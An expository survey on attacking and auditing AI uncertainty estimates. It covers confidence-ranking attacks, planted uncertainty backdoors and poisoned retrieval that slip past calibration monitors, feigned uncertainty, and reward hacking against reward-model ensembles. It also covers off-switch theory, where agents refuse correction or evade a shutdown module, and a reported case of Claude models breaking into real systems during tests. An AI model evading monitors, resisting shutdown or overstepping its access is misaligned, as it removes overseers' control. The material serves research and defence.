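Suppose a model classifies ten images and gets eight right. Its confidence is 0.9 for each right answer and 0.6 for each wrong one, and an overseer accepts only answers above 0.8, so all eight accepted answers are right. An attacker then alters four of the images so that confidence falls to 0.6 for two right answers and rises to 0.9 for both wrong ones. The overseer again accepts eight answers, but two of them are now wrong. Accuracy stays at 80%, average confidence at 0.84 and calibration error at 0.20. Only the ranking of answers by confidence has changed, which lowers AUROC from 1 to 0.375. A monitor without access to the correct answers would receive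 the same set of ten confidence values as before.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) demonstrated such attacks on ImageNet classifiers in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. In the harder version, the attacker could see only the target model's predicted labels and changed each pixel's brightness by at most 0.5% of its range. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage by averaging the error rate among the most confident answers over every possible cut-off. If the confidence ranking were random, this average would equal the model's overall error rate.

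| Model | Overall error | Average over cut-offs, before | Average over cut-offs, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, softmax | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% |
| EfficientNet, softmax | 22.3% | 6.9% | 18.5% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50 networks | 22.4% | 6.4% | 27.9% |
| MobileNetV2, Monte Carlo dropout | 28.2% | 9.5% | 21.3% |

After the attacks on the single ResNet50 and the ensemble, confident answers were wrong more often than less confident ones. In both attacks, the attacker had prepared the changes on other ResNet50 networks. When the attacker prepared them on different kinds of network, the ensemble's figure was 18.2%.

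Attackers with full access to a model did more damage. For EfficientNet, the average reached 55.3%, close to the 55.8% that the worst possible ranking would give, and nearly all the answers in its most confident fifth were wrong. Ensembles resisted somewhat better than single networks, but training a model on attacked images gave little protection. The attacker's main obstacle is the need to know which answers are right, or to have a good substitute such as a more accurate model.

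Researchers have since extended these attacks to other models, including graph networks (*The Confidence Trap*, 2026). They have also made some progress on defences. *CalCErt* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how badly calibrated a medical image classifier can become at each level of confidence, provided changes to the image stay below a set size.

### Triggers planted in language models

An attacker with access to a model's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, planted backdoors in four open language models using 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They trained the models to spread their probability almost evenly over the options when the trigger was present, without changing which option was most likely. With six options, the chosen answer's confidence would then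 be little more than 17%.

The simplest trigger raised uncertainty on every test question for three of the models and on 97.2% for the fourth, counting any rise, however small. Zeng and colleagues also tried three defences on one of the models, Mistral-7B. Further training on clean questions left the success rate at 100%, removing unusual words from the input lowered it to 98%, and removing a fifth of the model's weights lowered it to 76.8%.

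A calibration test on ordinary questions would miss an uncertainty backdoor, because those questions don't contain the trigger. An overseer could instead search for the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) recovered single-token triggers by trying many candidates. When the trigger was a concept, such as prominent US politicians, the search could identify only the general category. These backdoors changed what the models wrote, so a search for an uncertainty backdoor would also have to compare probabilities.

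### False documents and confident answers

Attacks can also change a model's answers while its confidence stays high. Many language models retrieve documents or web pages before answering, and an attacker can plant false ones. In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), poisoned pages cut the accuracy of a model called Jev 1.13 from 94.8% to 36.8%, but its average confidence was still 83.4%.

The wording of an answer may give little warning that a system's source documents have been poisoned. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about building rules. False documents lowered its accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but the share of strongly worded answers by only 4.3, and it hedged as often as before. Asking the model to rate its own answers worked a little better. It gave them the top rating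 95% of the time with clean documents and 75% with poisoned ones.

*When Context Bites* (2026) found that poisoned documents raised the token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B and made its answers to the same question more alike across ten runs. An overseer who measured confidence by agreement between runs would have trusted the poisoned answers more than the clean ones.

Attacks on stated confidence are often easier to detect. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small changes to questions that would lower a model's stated confidence. Swapping, replacing and deleting words lowered it by an average of 7.6 percentage points across two models, three question sets and four ways of asking. These edits also changed 42% of the originally correct answers, so an accuracy check could have detected the attack.

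### Feigned uncertainty

The operator of a model may also want it to appear less certain than it is. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) illustrates this abuse with a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but could attract a regulator's attention by refusing them openly. Instead, the lender makes its model unsure about them and sends them to a long review with demanding requirements, so that many give up.

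Rabanser and colleagues built such models by fine-tuning them to have low confidence for a chosen group while still giving the right answers. The table shows results for two image datasets and two datasets of personal records. The last column is the gap between accuracy and confidence in the confidence bin the operator targeted.

| Task | Targeted group | Share of data | Accuracy in group, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | Gap in the bin |
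|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | Willow trees | 1.0% | 92.0%, 92.2% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.58 |
| Estimating age from faces | White males | 22.9% | 61.7%, 61.8% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Predicting loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans | 2.2% | 93.6%, 93.7% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Predicting income | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.3%, 76.3% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.09 |

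An accuracy audit would find nothing, but calibration got worse in every case. The overall calibration error may make detection look easier than it is. Willows are 1% of the photographs, so changing the model's confidence in them alone could move the overall error by at most 0.02. Most of the 0.116 rise must have come from changed confidence in other photographs. An operator who disturbed those photographs less would be harder to catch using the overall error, which is a good reason to check each bin separately.

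### An audit with cryptographic proof

An auditor who asks for a model's confidence values can't be sure that the operator is reporting them honestly, and operators rarely want to hand over the model. Confidential Guardian deals with both problems using zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The audit works as follows:

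1. The operator makes a cryptographic commitment to the model, which hides its weights but prevents the operator from changing them later.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with correct answers.
3. The operator runs the model on each case and proves that the resulting probabilities came from the committed model.
4. The protocol sorts the cases into bins by confidence and compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin.
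5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below an agreed tolerance.

The calibration test is needed even if the operator proves that it ran the model correctly, because a model trained to report falsely low confidence can also be run correctly. The result protects customers only if the operator also proves that the decisions they receive come from the same committed model.

The proof's running time and communication depend on the size of the model. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model. For the face model, Rabanser and colleagues estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image, so an audit with 10,000 faces would take more than five weeks on such a laptop.

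The audit can detect feigned uncertainty only if the reference data include enough of the affected people. Suppose the data cover 10,000 loan applicants, of whom 200 belong to a group the lender wants to avoid. The model is right about 190 of them but gives each a confidence of 0.55. Another 600 applicants are hard to judge, and the model is right about 330 of them, so its confidence of 0.55 is correct. Across these 800 applicants, the model's accuracy is 65%, and the gap of 0.10 between accuracy and confidence exceeds a tolerance of 0.05. If the data contained only 20 members of the group, 19 of them judged correctly, the gap would be about 0.013 and the lender would pass. With no members of the group, the gap would be zero. Rabanser and colleagues confirmed this effect by removing more and more of the affected group from their reference data, which made detection less reliable on every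 data set.

Even with good coverage, the model's overconfidence about other applicants in the same bin could cancel out its underconfidence about the group, so an auditor who suspects discrimination should also test the group on its own. Failing the audit doesn't prove bad intent, because a model can be badly calibrated by accident.

### Picking the best of many scores

Uncertainty estimates can go wrong in a similar way without an attacker. Developers often use best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes many answers to a question and they keep the one that a reward model scores highest. That answer may be very good, or the reward model may overrate it.

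Suppose a reward model scores 100 answers that all have a true quality of 0, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 on average, and all of it is error. With 10 answers it would be about 1.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

Selection does help when the answers differ in quality. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of about 3.5 and an average true quality of about 1.8. It is far better than a random answer, but its true quality is on average 0.7 below that of the best answer, and its score overstates its quality by 1.8.

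Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove limits on both effects for errors whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If the variance of the errors is at most $v$ and there are $K$ answers, then apart from any error common to all the answers,

$$\text{average overstatement}\le\sqrt{2v\ln K},\qquad \text{average loss of quality}\le 2\sqrt{2v\ln K}.$$

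For 100 answers and $v=1$, the first limit is about 3.0. It grows slowly as the search widens, but it never stops growing.

### Ensembles of reward models

Averaging several reward models lowers $v$, but only as far as their errors differ. If each of $J$ models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error})=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right),\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

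Disagreement here means the variance of the models' scores for one answer. With five models, $\sigma=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the variance of the average error is 0.6. The winner among 100 equally good answers is then overrated by 1.9 instead of 2.5, and adding more models would never bring this below about 1.8. If the correlation rises to 0.9, the variance of the average error rises to 0.92 while the disagreement falls from 0.40 to 0.08, so the ensemble appears more certain even though searching against it overrates the winner more.

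The early experiments, which Afrin and Shihab summarise, are consistent with this. Gleave and Irving (2022) used disagreement between reward models to choose which examples people should label next. This did no better than choosing at random, and the models' estimated epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to their errors. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles often reduced the damage from optimising against a reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles helped more when their members already differed before being fine-tuned as reward models, but did not eliminate the failures that all members shared.

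More recent evidence suggests that errors are often strongly correlated. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine language-model judges were worth about two independent votes. By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.44 is enough to reduce nine votes to about two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's own tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones.

In a test of how much ensembles help in practice, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. About 37% of the problems had at least one right answer among the 32. Picking the answer with the highest average score gave a right answer for 10% of the problems. Compared with using one reward model at a time, the full ensemble picked right answers for 2.8 percentage points more of the problems and was less prone to overrate the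 answers it picked.

Using disagreement as a warning added little. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, picked a right answer for 10.8% of the problems, one more problem than taking the plain average. This is a single task with a weak language model, so it doesn't rule out larger gains elsewhere. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still optimises the lowest estimate in an ensemble, following Coste and colleagues. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that ensembles are too expensive for most organisations, which typically train one reward model per domain, and looks for a pessimistic score that needs only one reward model.

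No method that uses only the reward models' scores can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose every model scores long answers one point too high. The scores, and the disagreement between them, would be the same if long answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds in general, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence of quality.

That evidence can also mislead, because if the overseer uses a stronger model as the reference, random errors in the reference's scores look like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Using two references with independent errors would solve this, but independence is hard to establish. Two reference models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where they tended to prefer opposite answers.

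### Error rates after selection

Selecting the highest-scoring answer also invalidates the stated error rates of tests calibrated on randomly drawn answers. In the example with 100 equally good answers, the range within 1.96 of the score contains the true quality of a random answer 95% of the time. It contains the true quality of the highest-scoring answer only 8% of the time, because all 100 errors would have to be below 1.96. If the answers vary in quality, as in the second example, this rises to about 60%.

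Pass-or-fail checks have the same problem when an agent can try repeatedly, just as repeated tests at the 5% level accumulate false alarms. If a check wrongly passes 5% of bad answers and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 20 bad answers has a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. This can happen even if the agent knows nothing about the check and isn't trying to deceive anyone.

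One remedy is to widen the interval to account for the number of answers searched. An interval of about 3.5 standard deviations on each side would cover all 100 answers at once, including the winner, with 95% probability. Calculating that width requires knowing the distribution of errors far into its tails. Afrin and Shihab derived a guarantee that needs only a limit on the size of the errors and suitable reference scores. Their guarantee was too loose to be informative when estimated from 80 problems, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

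A more practical remedy is to calibrate on the answers that the search selects. An engineer can run the full search on several hundred questions, have people mark each selected answer, and set the conformal threshold from those marks. The guarantee then applies to selected answers on new questions from the same source, as long as the search stays the same. Afrin and Shihab's limits also apply to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors remain calibrated given everything the search has already tried. Training a language model against a reward model can break this condition because each update favours answers that the reward model overrates, so people have to keep marking newly selected answers as training continues.

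## Agents that defer to people when uncertain

A deferential agent decides for itself when to involve a person, whereas an overseer decides when to run the monitors described so far. If the agent is overconfident about what people want, it can fail to ask them.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the decision whether to defer as a game between a person and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is $U$. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know $U$, so it holds a probability distribution over $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows $U$, either lets it act or switches it off.

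A rational person allows the action when $U$ is at least zero. Waiting is therefore worth the average of $\max(U,0)$, and the gain over the robot's best alternative is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation.

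Suppose the robot's belief is a normal distribution with mean $\mu=1$ and standard deviation $\sigma=2$. For a positive mean, the gain is

$$\Delta=\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma)-\mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. There is a 31% chance that the action is harmful, and the average harm in those cases is 1.28, so letting the person decide gains about 0.40.

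Now suppose the robot wrongly estimates the standard deviation as 0.2. It then calculates a chance of harm of about 3 in 10 million and estimates the gain from asking at about 0.00000001. If asking reduces the value of the outcome by 0.05, perhaps because it takes up the person's time, the robot acts without asking and misses a real net benefit of 0.35. With the same reduction, it stops asking once its estimate of the standard deviation falls below about 0.85.

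Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent overconfident about the value of its actions will be hard to correct. But making the agent as uncertain as possible would leave it bad at choosing what to propose. In their simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Safe deference in this model therefore requires a sound uncertainty estimate.

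### Errors in the reward model or the prior

Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that an agent can be suitably uncertain and still refuse to be corrected. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory of cooperation that the off-switch game is based on. In Carey's main example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

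In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the agent calculates the value of the risky action as $2+52\theta$. This is either 2 or 54, so the agent chooses the risky action over the safe one whatever $\theta$ is. The agent learns only about $\theta$ from the person's orders, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of all games, the agent is faulty and $\theta = 1$, so it loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the person gives.

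Adding an off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because a faulty agent expects to do better by continuing. A calibration test on $\theta$ would miss the fault, which is in how the agent calculates value from $\theta$. Its uncertainty about $\theta$ may be perfectly calibrated.

Carey adds that an error in the prior could cause the same problem. Suppose the agent has the right formula but starts with a probability of 1 in 20,000 that $\theta$ is 1, and assumes that people give a random order 1% of the time. An order to take the safe action raises the probability to about 1%. The risky action still has an expected value of about 1.5, so the agent treats the order as a mistake and disobeys. If the prior were exactly zero, no number of orders would raise the probability.

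Carey argues that developers cannot feasibly make an agent uncertain about everything that might matter, including its own formula, because reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. They will have to use approximations, which can also contain errors. The theorem about the off-switch game is correct, but it assumes that the faults for which people want an off switch are absent.

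### An agent that has learned all it can

Another objection concerns what happens as the agent learns. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

The agent defers because it expects to learn something from the person's decision. But it can also learn by watching what people do, and once it has learned everything it can, their decisions give it no new information. If no observation can reduce its remaining uncertainty, the agent acts on its average estimate. An agent that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off now, so that it can act on its better knowledge later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information,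 and they note that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

In the earlier example, suppose the agent can observe people before acting, and each observation gives a reading of $U$ with a standard deviation of 2. If the agent's estimate stays at 1, five observations reduce the standard deviation of that estimate from 2 to 0.82. If asking lowers utility by 0.05, the agent then stops asking, which is reasonable if the readings are sound. But if people approve of the action because they can't see a side effect, every reading may be too high by the same amount. The true value of $U$ could then be −1, and the agent would still stop asking after five observations.

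Defenders of the approach reply that an agent whose prior includes people's true wishes, and which learns correctly, would be right to refuse shutdown, because shutting it down would be a mistake. On this view the objection is about wrong priors, which are a problem for almost any method, not just deference. Some add that the agent's uncertainty may last long enough to be useful while researchers improve their models of people.

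The reply seems right about where the problem comes from, but it gives an overseer little reassurance. The posterior of a misspecified model also narrows, so the agent can't tell from a narrow posterior whether its model is misspecified.

### When the agent doubts the answer

Even a well-informed person can misspeak or press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They prove that an agent certain of a person's preferences will defer to that person only if the person never makes a mistake.

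Overconfidence therefore makes the agent less tolerant of human error. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, regardless of the stakes. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, waiting is worthwhile if $\epsilon$ is below 22%. With a believed standard deviation of 0.2, the limit falls to about 1 in 100 million, even if asking carries no penalty.

The philosopher Sven Neth develops this point with an example about a hotel. As Neth (2025) describes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, an AI assistant thinks that the value of a booking to its user, Alice, is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, asking is worth

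$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times45-0.1\,\epsilon\times5=40.5-41\epsilon,$$

which is less than 40 when $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%.

The assistant would still take Alice's answer as information if it were free to ignore it. With $\epsilon$ at 2%, the booking has an expected value of about 2.8 even after she refuses, so the assistant would book anyway. Using her answer as information is therefore different from deferring, which means giving up the choice.

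Neth also questions whether an agent would always accept the information. The theorem about free information applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated agent might reasonably doubt its own reliability. Any such doubt makes refusing free information rational in some situations. Agents designed to give extra weight to bad outcomes may also avoid evidence that could mislead them.

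One reply is that an assistant with good reason to doubt Alice's answer should not always follow it. Neth accepts this for an assistant with a sensible prior. But deference was attractive because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly, and they now have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard. Another reply is that failures to defer may be rare. Neth responds that misleading signals are common among people and that a single failure could do irreversible damage. The hotel example shows that the guarantee fails under quite ordinary conditions, but it doesn't show how often real systems would refuse to defer, and current language models may not calculate expected utilities at all.

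Private information can also stop an agent from deferring when neither side makes mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues describe an assistant that writes code to delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The computer is equally likely to run either version, and the code is equally likely to suit either.

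| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best rule is to approve version 2.0 and refuse version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code without asking is the right policy here and not a sign of overconfidence. An overseer would need to know what the agent and the user could each see before interpreting how often the agent asks.

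### A trial period of obedience

An agent could instead test whether its model of people fits the orders it receives, as Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). Their agent assumes that an action's value is a weighted sum of known features, $\theta^{\top}\phi(a)$, where $\phi(a)$ lists the features and $\theta$ holds the person's unknown weights. The person orders action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\theta^{\top}\phi(a)/\beta)$, so worse orders are rarer, and a larger $\beta$ makes orders more random.

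With the right model, an agent that infers the weights and acts on them does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. With important features missing from its model, it can do worse. Milli and colleagues therefore have it obey for the first $B$ orders. For each order $o_i$, it finds the weights $\hat\theta_i$ that make that single order most likely, and checks whether an agent with those weights would have chosen the same action:

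$$\tilde O_1=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\Bigl[\arg\max_a\hat\theta_i^{\top}\phi_i(a)=o_i\Bigr].$$

If the model is adequate, some set of weights should nearly always make the ordered action the best, so the share $\tilde O_1$ should be close to 1. After the trial, the agent acts on its own estimate if $\tilde O_1$ exceeds $1-\epsilon$, for a small tolerance $\epsilon$, and otherwise keeps obeying.

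A missing feature lowers the share. Suppose the agent knows only one feature. Whatever weight it gives that feature, the best action must have either the highest or the lowest value of it. If there are ten actions and the person cares only about something else, the ordered action will be at one of those extremes about 20% of the time. The agent would expect about two matches in ten orders and would keep obeying.

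Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions, ten features, $\beta=2$ and a trial of ten orders, drawing the weights and features from standard normal distributions. When features were missing, the agent with the test earned more than one that acted on its estimates from the start, and when none were missing, the two did equally well. Irrelevant extra features did less damage than missing ones, because they made the agent more obedient and it still eventually learned the right weights. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should risk including too many features rather than too few.

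The test is weaker when the agent's model is flexible. If the agent knows nine of the ten features, its ten actions are ten points in nine dimensions, and (barring coincidences) each is a corner of the shape they form. So for each action, some set of weights makes it the best. The agent can explain 100% of the orders when each is considered on its own, and the test can't reveal the missing feature no matter how long the trial lasts. The rule doesn't fit one set of weights to all the orders together, which would be a stricter test.

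The rule also fails to detect other kinds of fault. Carey's counterexample is an agent that represents a good action and a bad action as the same action. It sees the person order this action every time, so it passes the trial perfectly. When it acts for itself, it always performs the bad one. If the good action were shutting down, the agent could ignore instructions to shut down forever. The trial also happens only once, so it gives no protection if a new feature matters in a later situation.

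### Confidence in the whole set of goals

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, let the agent keep testing its model as it works. The robot has a set of possible goals, each with a cost function $C_\theta$, and assumes that a person provides input $u$ with probability

$$P(u\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)}.$$

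Here a high $\beta$ means the person's input fits the goal closely, the reverse of its role in the previous test. A value of $\beta=0$ means the input looks random. Most earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer $\beta$ together with the goal and call it situational confidence.

Suppose a person can choose between two paths, and one scores 1 lower than the other under a given goal. The person would take the lower-scoring path 4.7% of the time with $\beta=3$ and 47.5% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. Seeing them take it therefore multiplies the odds of $\beta=0.1$ over $\beta=3$ by about ten. If the person's choices favour the lower $\beta$ under every goal, the robot infers that none of its goals explains what the person is doing. An ordinary posterior over goals might instead favour the goal that fits least badly.

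In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup across a table with a laptop on it. The robot's possible goals covered efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people steered the cup away from the laptop, the robot's confidence in the correct goal was high in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which was not among the robot's goals, its confidence was low in every demonstration.

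From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became wrongly confident that the laptop was what mattered. The robot made the opposite error with distance from the table, which it did know about. People lowered the cup gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once, so the robot couldn't clearly identify the goal from a single demonstration, but could from all 12 combined.

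For physical corrections, the robot needs an answer almost immediately, so Bobu and colleagues used an approximation. It compares the person's push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\bigl(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\bigr)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Someone pushing the cup straight down towards the table wastes little effort, so $\hat\beta$ is high. Someone twisting the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but that would be an inefficient way of lowering it, so $\hat\beta$ is low and the robot learns little from the change in height.

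In a further study, 12 people corrected the robot during four tasks. When their corrections concerned something outside the robot's set of goals, the robot that estimated $\beta$ came significantly closer to the intended behaviour than one with a fixed value. When the corrections concerned a known goal, the two did not differ significantly. Estimating $\beta$ therefore reduced mistaken learning without evident harm, though only in simple movement tasks with a few features.

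Low situational confidence can mean that the robot lacks the right goal, or that it has the right goal but a wrong model of how people act on it. A tired person and a person pursuing a goal the robot lacks can push it in the same inefficient way. Bobu and colleagues say their method can't separate these explanations. They also warn that a larger set of goals makes misspecification harder to detect, because one of the goals will usually fit any single input. The robot then needs enough varied inputs that no single goal could explain them all.

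The idea came from work on predicting where people will walk. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a small quadcopter flying in a room with a walking person. The quadcopter expects the person to head straight for a known goal and updates its confidence in that model at every step. About ten candidate values of $\beta$ were enough. The method also gives old evidence less weight over time, so confidence can recover or fall as the person's behaviour changes.

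When the person steps around a coffee spill that the quadcopter doesn't know about, confidence drops and the predicted positions spread out. The quadcopter then takes a more cautious route, keeping the predicted risk of collision below 1%. As Fisac and colleagues point out, that 1% depends on the model. Even $\beta=0$ assumes that each movement is random. A person who took 16 steps in random directions would typically end up about four steps away, while one walking steadily towards an unknown door would be 16 steps away. Frequent updating reduces this problem, but even wide predictions can still give too little probability to the places where the person actually goes.

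### Asking for help with unfamiliar inputs

These checks all depend on people acting in ways that conflict with the model, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation may have to decide before anyone reacts. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) studied an idealised agent that considers many models of the world and judges each plan by the worst result that any of the likelier models predicts. The agent can also hand control to a mentor.

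As a simplified example, suppose an agent has three models with posterior probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and a plan is worth 10, 8 and −100 under them. The plan's average value is about 6.6. If the agent adds models, from most to least likely, until they cover 95% of the probability, it includes only the first two, and its worst case is 8. If it requires 99%, it must include the third, so its worst case is −100 and it would rather let the mentor act. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing events of a kind that has never happened before. Over time, it does at least about as well as the mentor and asks the mentor to act less and less often. The proofs assume that the agent's set contains suitable models, including the true one. The agent can't account for a danger that none of its models predicts, however pessimistic it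 is.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can't safely learn by making mistakes. At each step it has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and it tries to keep the product of these chances high. A 0.1% risk per step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. They prove that, in general, the agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods, however, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

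In one method, the agent asks a mentor for help when a new input is too far from earlier inputs on which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. This could work even if the agent's stated confidence is the same for every input. But it needs a measure of distance that reflects the differences that affect which action is right. Two photographs of a road may be nearly identical except for a small child at the edge, and an agent that considered them similar would not ask for help.

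An agent can carry on with a task despite evidence that it was misinformed about its situation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it found no attempt at concealment. The assessment doesn't show that the models calculated probabilities as the theories above assume. But a rule to ask when unsure would have helped only if they had treated the evidence as a reason for doubt.

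### What to do after an alarm

Once an agent fails a self-check, it should not use the suspect model to decide whether to ask a person for help. In the off-switch example, an agent that believed the standard deviation was 0.2 would calculate that help was worth almost nothing, even after failing the check. Designers therefore have to decide in advance how the agent will respond to a failed check.

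The studies above describe different responses. Milli and colleagues' agent keeps obeying, and Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter moves more cautiously. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task should stop and ask, while one that receives occasional corrections could discard any it can't explain and carry on. Discarding an accidental bump may be sensible, but discarding an instruction to stop would be dangerous, since the fault that keeps the robot from explaining the instruction may be the reason the person gave it.

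*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets out three conditions under which stopping on request protects people. The agent must be obedient, shutting down whenever someone tells it to. It must ensure that the person is vigilant, requesting shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation. And it must be cautious, so that shutting it down leaves people no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions has a non-negative expected value for the person. The person requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and the agent complies, so the expected outcome is at least as good as shutdown, which is no worse than the baseline.

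These conditions help in choosing a response:

- Obeying protects people only if someone is paying attention and knows enough to give good orders. Frequent false alarms could make that less likely.
- Pausing requires a safe way to stop. A program that drafts emails can simply wait, but a car on a motorway has to reach the hard shoulder first. The agent has to preserve such an option before the alarm goes off, since it may be too late to create one afterwards.
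- Handing over requires the person to receive what the agent knows. In the file-deletion example, a user who makes every decision without seeing the code gets 1 instead of 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, the person can make all the decisions without any loss. They also show that a limited channel can make the best policy less deferential than no channel at all, so a brief warning may not be enough.

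A faulty agent may also fail to carry out the planned response. Carey recommends a small, separately verified module that detects shutdown commands and overrides everything else. In the game with the sign error, this module lets the person order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which raises the expected value to at least 0.9. The module works even if the agent's prior and reward model are wrong.

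The agent must also have no incentive to get around the module. When Carey gave the faulty agent a way to avoid the states in which the switch worked, the agent used it, and the expected value became negative again. One proposed remedy is to give the agent the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's example, this worked if avoiding the switch slightly reduced the agent's reward, but failed if avoiding it brought even a trivial gain, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.
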